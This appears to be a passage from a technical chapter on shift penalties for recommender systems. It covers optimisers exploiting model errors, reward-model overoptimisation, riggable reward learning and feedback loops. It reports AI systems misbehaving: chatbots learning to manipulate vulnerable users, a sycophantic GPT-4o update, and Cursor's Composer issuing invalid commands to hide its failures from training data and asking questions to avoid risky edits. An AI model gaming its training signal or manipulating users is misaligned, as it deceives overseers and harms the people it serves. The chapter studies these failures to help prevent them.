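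## Optimisers that exploit errors in the model

A preference-dynamics model can be right about most recommenders and wrong about the one a platform uses, because the platform searches for a recommender that scores well. A recommender can score well under a shift penalty by changing people's preferences very little, or by changing them in ways that the model underestimates. Scoring well through the model's mistakes is called model exploitation, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

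### The best of a hundred policies

Suppose a designer compares 100 policies, each of which would shift users' preferences by 1.0. The model's estimates of these shifts are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. The designer picks the policy with the smallest estimated shift. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen policy's estimated shift is about 1.0 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, even though its true shift is 1.0.

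A longer search makes the winner look better without making it any better.

| Policies compared | Average estimated shift of the winner | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

Reinforcement learning searches through an enormous number of policies. The model makes similar errors about similar policies, so a million policies don't give a million independent chances to find an error that makes a policy look better than it is, but a larger search is still more likely to find one.

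Setting a limit instead of picking the best policy doesn't avoid the problem. If the designer approves any policy with an estimated shift below 0.8, a policy with a true shift of 1.0 passes about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that when candidates need a favourable error of at least one standard deviation to pass, as here, those that pass have an average error of about 1.5 standard deviations. Policies with a true shift of 1.0 that pass therefore appear, on average, to cause a shift of about 0.7.

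The same paper gives a formula for policies that really do differ. The model overstates the winner's advantage by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the group typically beats the average, and h² is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences. If true shifts also vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, h² is one half. The best-looking of 100 policies then appears to cause a shift of 0.29 and really causes about 0.65. The search has found a better policy than average, but half of the apparent improvement is an illusion.

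Noise alone would be fairly easy to deal with. The designer could estimate the winner's shift again from fresh data, and the new error would be as likely to be unfavourable as favourable. Searching harder also wouldn't make the true result worse on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when the errors are independent, normally distributed noise, a higher estimated score still implies a higher true score, though the true score rises by less.

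### Errors that fresh data will not correct

Many errors are systematic rather than random. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example in which the model is accurate and the data are unlimited and randomised, yet the optimised choice is worthless.

Their example applies to a recommender that decides what share of a user's feed to give to her favourite topic. Suppose the true benefit to her rises in a straight line until the share reaches 99%, then falls to zero at 100%, when she sees nothing else. The designer tries random shares across the whole range and fits a straight line through zero. The line explains 96% of the variation in benefit, and its average error is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the line never turns down, so the recommender picks a share of 100%, where the predicted benefit is 0.995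 and the true benefit is zero. Refitting to new data would give the same line.

Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop may be unlikely in practice. They needed it only because their example involves choosing a single quantity. A real recommender chooses among huge numbers of combinations of users and items, so there are many more places where a model can be badly wrong without much effect on its average error.

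A more flexible model can have a related problem, because the techniques used to stop it from fitting noise pull its estimates towards zero where data are scarce. In a model of preference shift, an estimate near zero means that a policy is harmless, so the model could predict the least harm from the behaviour on which it has the least data.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no method of assignment could beat a random one. A standard method, which uses a fitted model both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them, reported gains in employment of about 60%. Published studies of real programmes had reported gains of 22% to 75%. (One of the teams behind those studies has since established real gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions.)

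This way of evaluating decisions is common. Of 55 sampled papers in the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement, 53 used a model to estimate the improvement. In 25 of those, the researchers defended the estimate by citing the model's accuracy. A platform would be making the same argument if it justified its shift penalty by how well the model predicts clicks.

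### Histories unlike the training data

The straight line in the feed example fails in a region that makes up 1% of the data, but optimisation led to that region, so only the line's accuracy there mattered. A preference-dynamics model has a similar problem when a recommender pushes people persistently in one direction, because the model's training data may contain few or no histories of that kind.

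The training data in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* show how rare such histories can be. In half of the simulated histories, the recommender chose each slate at random from 72 possibilities, centred on 36 evenly spaced directions on the circle of tastes. Only about 19% of those slates are centred within 30 degrees of any given direction. All ten slates would push that way in about one history in 13 million, and the study had only 10,000 histories. Such a history is even rarer in the other half of the data, where most slates were evenly balanced. Yet a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement might produce it for many users.

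The network was trained on many single pushes in each direction, so it may still extrapolate sensibly to ten in a row. However, any error at the second step becomes part of the history at the third.

### Estimated and true scores in the 2022 study

The same study trained two long-horizon recommenders entirely inside its learned model, one with the shift penalty and one without. It then compared the model's estimates of their scores with their true scores.

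| | No penalty, estimated | No penalty, true | With penalty, estimated | With penalty, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Value by initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| Value by preferences under random recommendations | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Combined score | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score by 3.81 points, and 3.31 of those points came from a single row. The model predicted that users would still have found some value in their choices if they had developed their tastes under random recommendations, when in fact they would have disliked those choices. Its estimate of engagement, which a platform can at least compare with how people behave, was almost exactly right, so a platform that checked only engagement would have found nothing wrong.

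Subtracting the third row from the first gives the size of the shift penalty. The model estimated the unpenalised recommender's departure from the random baseline at 5.0, but the actual departure was 8.2. A designer willing to accept a departure of up to 6 would have approved this recommender.

This hardly counts as exploitation. The unpenalised recommender was trained only to raise engagement, so the error in the third row did not increase its reward. The model also overestimated the score of a recommender that was trained on the true users and never used the model, by 2.58 points (8.91 estimated, 6.33 actual). Most of the error therefore probably comes from unfamiliar histories. The model failed to detect the harm where the recommender influenced users most, which is where a designer most needs it to be accurate.

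The penalised recommender could have gained from the model's errors, because the model calculated its penalty throughout training. If it had exploited them, its true score should have been well below the model's estimate, but it was slightly higher (15.52 against 15.15). The model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, by a wide margin. These results are encouraging, and the study provides no evidence that recommenders game the penalty.

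However, the test was easy to pass. At each step the recommender could choose from only six types of slate, each a broad mix of content, so it had little opportunity to find a combination for which the model's predictions were wrong. Its users started with similar tastes, and the penalty kept the recommender close to the baseline, which was well represented in the training data. A real platform chooses among millions of videos for people who have little in common.

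### How the gap grows with optimisation

The most detailed evidence on how these errors grow comes from reward models, neural networks that learn to score a chatbot's answers from people's comparisons of different answers. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a chatbot to get high scores from a small model and checked the results with the large one.

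One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the chatbot from its original behaviour by a distance *d*, the square root of a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. The true score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constant α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gains disappear as the answers become less like the small model's training data. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole improvement is gone at twice that distance, while the small model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the true score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

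Recent experiments have found the same pattern. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier chose the best of many candidate answers. The true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 with 2,048, while the verifier's score kept rising. When candidates were instead selected by executing them, the true score climbed steadily to 0.83. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model rewarded for surface features of its answers raised that reward from −0.5 to 1.7, but the true reward stayed close to zero throughout, without the early improvement seen in the first experiment.

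More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true improvement that a reward model can support:

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL divergence the designer allows, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may make the results worse. Because of the logarithm and the square root, 500 times as many comparisons raise the data-dependent part of the limit by only about 40%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people, the best achievable true score grew at close to the predicted rate.

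The theorem is about choosing good answers, so it doesn't directly apply to models of how people change. If something similar holds for those models, a platform can't rely on its enormous logs to make hard optimisation safe. It would have to limit how far the recommender departs from the behaviour in those logs.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

Simulated users are a closer parallel to preference-dynamics models than reward models are, because they must predict what a person will do next. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small assistants by reinforcement learning in conversations with different simulated users. Two other language models scored the conversations. One simulated user was a language model told to act as a user, and another had been trained further on messages that real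 people had sent to chatbots.

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator fitted to human messages to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. The scoring models and the rest of the training were the same, so the difference came from the simulator.

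Two further results matter for anyone who plans to use a language model inside a shift penalty. First, using a larger, more capable model as the role-player produced no significant improvement, but enlarging the simulator fitted to human messages did. Second, the gap between assistants grew during conversations with the fitted simulator. An assistant trained with a role-player did progressively worse as the follow-up messages became less like those in its training. These conversations lasted at most five exchanges, while a recommender may influence someone for years.

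Simulated users are also too easy to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed up to 77.8% of their tasks with simulated customers and 63.6% with real ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant details at the start, put up with the agent's mistakes and never became really frustrated. An error in how easily simulated people change their minds would presumably distort training in the same way. If a simulated listener gives in to mere repetition, as the ordinary language model did in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, a system that trains with it will learn to repeat itself.

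A simple way to look for exploitation is to test a system with simulated users it did not train with. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained agents with a small simulator built from human conversations, then tested them with nine unfamiliar user models. They outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine. Such a test can still miss exploitation, because language models playing people tend to agree with one another more than with actual people, and a system could exploit a mistake that all nine share.

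### A system that knows people better than its penalty does

The recommenders trained inside the 2022 study's model could learn about users only from that model, so they could not discover any way of influencing people that the model left out. A system that learns from real people, or that starts as a language model with broad knowledge of human psychology, can find ways of influencing people that its penalty doesn't cover.

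Suppose a political video shifts a user's preferences by 0.1 during the day and by 0.3 late at night, when she is tired. The model used to calculate the penalty doesn't account for the time of day and predicts a shift of 0.1 either way. Each unit of real shift brings the platform 2 units of later engagement, and the penalty subtracts 3 from the recommender's score for each unit of predicted shift.

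| | Real shift | Engagement gained | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Late at night | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The recommender stops influencing her during the day but continues at night, when the videos affect her most. With an accurate model, the penalty at night would be 0.9 and the recommender would stop then too. It needs no information about the penalty or how it works, because training on real engagement is enough to reinforce the kinds of influence that are rewarded.

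*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable ones, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A penalty based on the average user would barely increase in such a case, because so few users are manipulated.

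Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an extreme version of the problem, in which an agent understands the world perfectly but maximises a flawed measure of what its designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent does worse than one that acts at random unless the measure contains a huge amount of information about the designer's wishes. Random behaviour is fairly safe in their model because causing a disaster takes skill. Roughly, the information required is the amount needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes needed to be sure that at least one is achievable.

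The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at most only about others in the same cluster. Human preferences are more orderly than that, so a designer would probably have to specify less than the theorem implies. The theorem's main lesson is that making the agent more capable without changing the measure can turn a tolerable objective into a dangerous one, and this doesn't seem to depend on the exact amount the designer must specify. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a measure with very little information can be useful if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises it.

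Experiments by Gao and colleagues appear to be evidence against this. When they replaced a chatbot with one five times the size, the gap between estimated and true scores hardly changed. But they compared only two models, both from the GPT-3 generation, and did not think either could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warned that their results might not hold for systems that could. Today's models are far more capable, so the experiments are weak evidence about them.

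The designer could use the more capable model in the penalty as well, so that the system has no advantage. This would help with gaps like the one about late-night videos. But evaluators that reason better are not necessarily harder to exploit, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The system may also keep learning about its users after the designer has trained the penalty's model. The designer would then have to keep refitting that model to new data from people the system had already influenced.

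## Systems that shape the data their model learns from

Refitting a preference-dynamics model to new data can correct errors that a system would exploit in a fixed model. But the system's behaviour influences the new data, so the system may be able to raise its score by changing what the model learns.

### A child asks for career advice

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that act on their values while still learning them. In their example, a child can't decide whether to value being a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and permanently adopts the answer. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

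A learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after each complete history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. It is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) × R,

is the same for every policy π, and riggable if some policies change it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. The child's rule can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

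| The child's belief | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

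If the parents agree, the child's career is settled before the child asks. If their answers are independent, asking either parent gives the same odds, but half the time they disagree and the choice of parent determines the career. If the child knows that they disagree, it can pick the easier career by choosing which parent to ask. The child would then ask the mother even if that meant losing 1 point in either career, because 9 points is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a course that is sure to lose reward under every reward function it might learn.

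Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The reward is still equally likely to depend on white or black winning, so the process is unriggable. But the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

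The child follows the same rule in every row of the table, so a designer can't certify the rule without knowing what the agent believes. Suppose the designer approves it, assuming that the parents always agree. But there is a 10% chance that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the agent has learned this. Asking the mother is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95, and asking the father is worth 5.05. The agent would give up as much as 0.9 points to ask the mother, although the designer concluded from the proof that it has no reason to.

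A platform makes a similar assumption if it treats a new user's clicks as evidence of a taste she already had. But if some videos create the taste, a recommender that has learned which videos do this can choose the preferences it will later have to satisfy.

### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent maximises a counterfactual reward function, the one it would have learned by following a fixed default policy.

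For a default policy π₀, the repaired process gives each reward function the probability

P(R | world) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, world) × P(R | h).

The agent's actual behaviour does not appear in this formula.

They tested the repair on a small grid. The father stands one step west of the agent and the mother two steps east. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies to the north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies to the south. Each move costs 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives the two careers equal weight. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

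| The parents' answers | Ordinary agent | True reward | Repaired agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
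| Unknown, but the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The ordinary agent has in effect learned in training that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids both. As long as it hasn't asked, half of its reward function still rewards the money, and it gives itself a score of 4.9. So even parents who always agree don't prevent this if the agent can predict their answer and choose not to ask.

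The repaired agent does at least as well in every row, partly because the experiment scores both agents by the mother's answer, which is also the repaired agent's target. If the father had been the right person to ask, the ordinary agent would have done better in the third row. The repair needs a designer to choose the right default policy and an accurate prediction of what people would have said under it. On the grid, the agent could learn the mother's answer by visiting her, but a platform has to estimate what a user would have preferred under the default policy from records that the recommender has already affected.

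Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designer therefore has to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Shifts that a system causes in its own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A recommender may change what a given user wants or who its users are. If inflammatory posts drive moderate people off a platform, average interest in such posts rises even though nobody's tastes have changed. A model refitted to platform-wide averages could wrongly represent this as a change in taste. Such shifts can also be beneficial, as when a collision warning prevents the collision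 it predicted.

An obvious safeguard is to train the system only on immediate reward, so that it gains nothing from future changes in its data. Krueger and colleagues found that this can fail. In their test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1, so an agent that maximizes only the current round's reward should never cooperate. Yet with Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

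This happened because the agent seldom changed its behaviour, so most examples of cooperation in its own data came from rounds that followed earlier cooperation and included the resulting bonus. The agent therefore attributed the bonus to its present action rather than its previous one. In the same way, a recommender could come to favour posts that change people, without any long-term planning.

Krueger and colleagues found the same problem when an outer process repeatedly copied the most successful learners. To try to prevent it, they rotated learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment went to the next learner. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in their simulated news recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used.

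### When the baseline follows the system

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes between feedback loops in which a model retrains on data it helped produce and loops in which users change their preferences. Both kinds of loop can distort an estimate of what people would want without the system.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommenders with users whose true preferences never changed. Some recommenders learned from users' behaviour once, and others retrained at every step. Repeated retraining made users behave more alike without making them better off. A preference-dynamics model that ignored the recommendations would misrepresent this as converging tastes. Testing the model on withheld records might not expose the error,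 because such tests give higher scores to systems that resemble the one that produced the records.

The size of these effects depends on the recommender and the measure. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated periodic retraining and found that each person's consumption grew steadily less varied under every recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that only some recommenders made users more alike.

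When people's preferences do change, refitting can gradually make a shift penalty ineffective. Suppose users would spend 20% of their viewing time on politics if the recommender did not influence them. The penalty keeps the recommender within 5 percentage points of the estimated baseline, and the recommender raises viewing by the full 5 points, to 25%. The platform refits its model and treats 25% as natural, and the recommender then pushes viewing to 30%. After six refits, the estimated baseline is 50%, yet the platform has never measured a shift of more than 5 points.

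Adding data from people whom the system has not influenced slows this drift. If a share w of the data comes from influenced users and the platform can't tell the two groups apart, the estimated baseline eventually settles at

20 + 5w / (1 − w) per cent.

The share of viewing that goes to politics settles at 25% when half the data come from influenced users, and at 65% when nine tenths do. If all the data come from influenced users, the share keeps rising until people watch only politics.

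Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a similar process for beliefs. In their model, an AI system learns from people's opinions and people learn from the system, each treating the other as independent evidence. People therefore count their own earlier opinions twice. If N − 1 people each give the system's opinion a weight λ₂ relative to their own, and the system gives each of theirs a weight λ₁, the group never settles on the truth when

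(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The model leaves out fact-checking and other outside sources of information, which could break the loop.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for such a loop in about 840,000 chatbot conversations. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of GPT replaced an old one. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed effects in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage because something else may have changed around the same time.

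### Keeping some data clean

The most direct protection is a group of people whom the system never influences. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it withheld it from a random 1% of users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that this group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. Researchers can use the group to compare people who have the algorithm with people who never had it. The later experiment on X could not make this comparison by switching the algorithm off, because those users had already been exposed to it.

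But personalised ranking affected even this group. Its members saw posts that users with personalised feeds had chosen to share, so the comparison probably understated the effect of ranking. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the comparison group influenced the system it was meant to be compared with. A platform that wants an independent baseline has to keep the comparison group's data out of training.

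The group's members also go without features they might like, which affects other people too. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work only if both people in a connection have them. If 10% of users never get new features, everyone else can't use such a feature with about a tenth of their connections. An analyst who doesn't correct for this will underestimate the feature's effect, even in a small experiment.

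Logged randomisation is a less drastic method, in which the platform chooses some recommendations at random and records the probability of each. If a video had a 10% chance of appearing, the analyst counts each record of it ten times, which corrects for how rarely the platform showed it. This requires showing people some things they don't want, and estimates for rarely shown items are noisy. It also can't undo earlier influence, so it measures people's tastes as the recommender has already shaped them.

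Random recommendations can also differ from ordinary ones in unintended ways. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which a platform replaced some users' taste profiles with profiles drawn at random from other users. Those users saw posts that were less popular as well as less personalized, so the comparison mixed the effects of both changes.

Platforms can also keep dated copies of their data and models. A copy made before a system launches can't contain that system's influence, and the dates of version changes made Qiu and colleagues' analysis possible. However, old data gradually become a worse guide to natural preferences, because the news changes and new people join.

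### Systems retrained on their users

Companies already retrain models on their users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Together with other changes, this made the chatbot flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company restored the previous version within days, but this could not reverse any effect the update had already had on users.

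*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta refined a social chatbot over 15 versions, partly using conversations with earlier ones. After the public launch, Meta released eight versions and tested each for a week against the version then in use. Seven increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. These tests have the same weakness as the drifting baseline. If every version made people 3 points keener on AI company than the last, each test could show a difference of at most 3 points, even though the total change over eight versions would be 24. A week may also be too short for most of the change to appear.

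The clearest case of a system shaping its own training data is Composer, a model that the coding company Cursor retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. The model therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept its failures out of the data. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed and fixed both problems.

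Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because they are trying to get things done. This is convincing for code, which either works or doesn't, but less so for a recommender that changes what its users want, because users like Bob the conspiracy theorist are satisfied with the result.

Freezing the model that interprets users' reactions prevents a system from changing how it is judged, but the frozen model's judgments still depend on what users know. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used simulated users and retrained small language models every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the models judged themselves, they improved and then got worse. For two weeks, four of five models trained with the best of three frozen judges stayed close to models trained on true outcomes. But the judge accepted few attempts, and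 by day 60 the models were no better than those that judged themselves. In a customer service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the model for.

Training a model on feedback can also change who uses it, and therefore whose feedback it learns from next. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on simulated feedback from audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. Depending on the model, the copies disagreed on 12% to 41% of new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. If people choose the model that suits their politics, each model's audience becomes more one-sided, and so does its feedback. In a test with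 one small model, training both copies on feedback from the whole population instead reduced their disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

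## Wrong models and penalties designed to withstand them

Clean data and better tests can make a preference-dynamics model more accurate, but no model of people will be exactly right. A designer therefore needs to know which errors would hide manipulation and which would only make the system too cautious.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a user's interest in politics, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in a month. An election is approaching, so her interest would have risen to 0.3 under random recommendations. The recommender has therefore shifted it by 0.2. A shift penalty based on a wrong model may be too small to prevent manipulation, or so large that the recommender avoids causing harmless changes.

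| Error | The penalty is too small if | The penalty is too large if |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced baseline | The baseline already includes some of the recommender's influence | The baseline leaves out changes that would have happened anyway |
| Wrong choice model | It assumes that people choose more reliably than they do | It assumes that they choose less reliably, or treats a new layout as a new taste |
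| Omitted influence | Friends pass on the recommender's influence, or other events hide it | The news changes people and the model blames the recommender |
| Horizon too short | The effect builds up slowly | The effect soon fades |

If the designer uses the user's initial preferences as the baseline, the estimated shift is 0.3, and the recommender is penalized for a change that the election caused. If the designer instead estimates a baseline of 0.45 from users the recommender has already influenced, the estimated shift is only 0.05.

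Errors in the choice model are less obvious. Assuming twice the true value of β, the reliability of people's choices, halves every estimated shift, and assuming half the true value doubles it. This may not matter if the recommender's reward also comes from inferred preferences, because the reward and the penalty then scale together, but if the reward is a count of clicks, the error changes only the penalty.

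Most models follow one user at a time, which makes the influence of friends easy to leave out. Suppose the recommender directly raises everyone's interest in politics by 0.1, and each user also adopts half of her friends' average change. Everyone's interest rises by 0.2, since 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. A model that treats her friends' opinions as unaffected by the recommender attributes only half of that rise to the recommender. Kanwal and Tran warn that alignment gets harder when people's preferences influence each other in this way.

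A penalty with a short time horizon underestimates gradual influence. If a feed raises a user's interest by 0.01 a day, a penalty with a three-day horizon measures a shift of 0.03, but the shift reaches 0.3 within a month. The penalty's horizon should therefore be at least as long as the system's planning horizon, although it could still miss side effects that appear later.

### How errors about bias spread into inferred values

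Preferences have to be inferred from people's choices, so an error in the model of how people choose leads to an error about what they value. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences.

In the worst case, when actions vary continuously, a person's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and the squared error in the values an observer infers can still exceed half of the largest error possible. However, the proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which would be a strange coincidence in real life.

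They also prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour.

The divergence is the KL divergence, and the constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this assumption means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the assumption, but many natural biases seem to satisfy it.

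They show that, for short-sighted people, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. This limit is loose, though. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of up to 50, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. More encouragingly, the errors were small in their simulations, which varied how short-sighted the simulated people were and how well those people understood their surroundings.

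They also collected data from 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then inferred where the landing pad was from the imitator's behaviour. As they made the assumed model more like the imitator, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. This was a fairly easy test because the researchers had only one unknown number to infer, and they improved the model by mixing in the correct one, which nobody can do with a real user.

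Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues' distance measure can make two sets of values look close even when they rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when both sets of values rank all policies identically. By this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or about how actions lead to later situations, can cause an error of about 0.5 in the inferred values.

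A small error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward function wrong by any amount. Suppose a designer assumes that a user's discount factor is 0.95 and finds a reward function that fits her behaviour. The designer could add 950 for every step that ends with her in a good mood and subtract 1,000 for every step that begins with her in one. If her discount factor is 0.95, these changes cancel out, because a loss of 1,000 at the next step counts as 950 now, so the altered function fits her behaviour just as well. But if her discount factor is really 0.96, the later loss counts as 960, and the altered function imposes a net penalty of 10 for every step that ends with her in a good mood. Scaling up both numbers makes this penalty as large as one likes.

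A sensible designer would reject such an odd reward function. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the set of possible reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one stays in the set. The size of this set may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, since Hong and colleagues had very few unknown values to infer, while Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. A platform that estimates hundreds of numbers per user is probably somewhere in between.

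Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in observed behaviour can lead to large errors in inferred values. For example, someone who slightly prefers cookery to politics behaves almost exactly like someone with the opposite slight preference. Skalse and Abate's measure of error ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts confusing these two people as the largest possible error. The confusion would hardly affect a shift penalty, but it would matter more to a system that pursues its best guess about someone's values as far as it can.

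By contrast, a wrong β is harmless by their measure, because it changes the size of the inferred values but not their order. The error still matters to a designer who sets a numerical limit on preference shift, because such a limit depends on the size of those values.

Later results depend on the type of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that if the person is only slightly mistaken about the task's objective, the values inferred from her behaviour work about as well in new settings as her own behaviour would. The proof assumes that she chooses well, apart from some randomness.

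*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is less reassuring. It proves that a reward function can cause severe misalignment if it gives even a little weight to being in a good position to get what one wants, as though that were enjoyable in itself. Suppose a woman saves for 100 days to go to a concert worth 10 points to her, then starts saving again. On the day she has a ticket, she is about 5 points better placed than on an average day, because the concert is so near. If the inferred reward function gives this advantage a weight of 3%, keeping the ticket forever scores about 0.15 points a day and going to concerts scores about 0.1, so an assistant that maximized this function would stop her from ever going.

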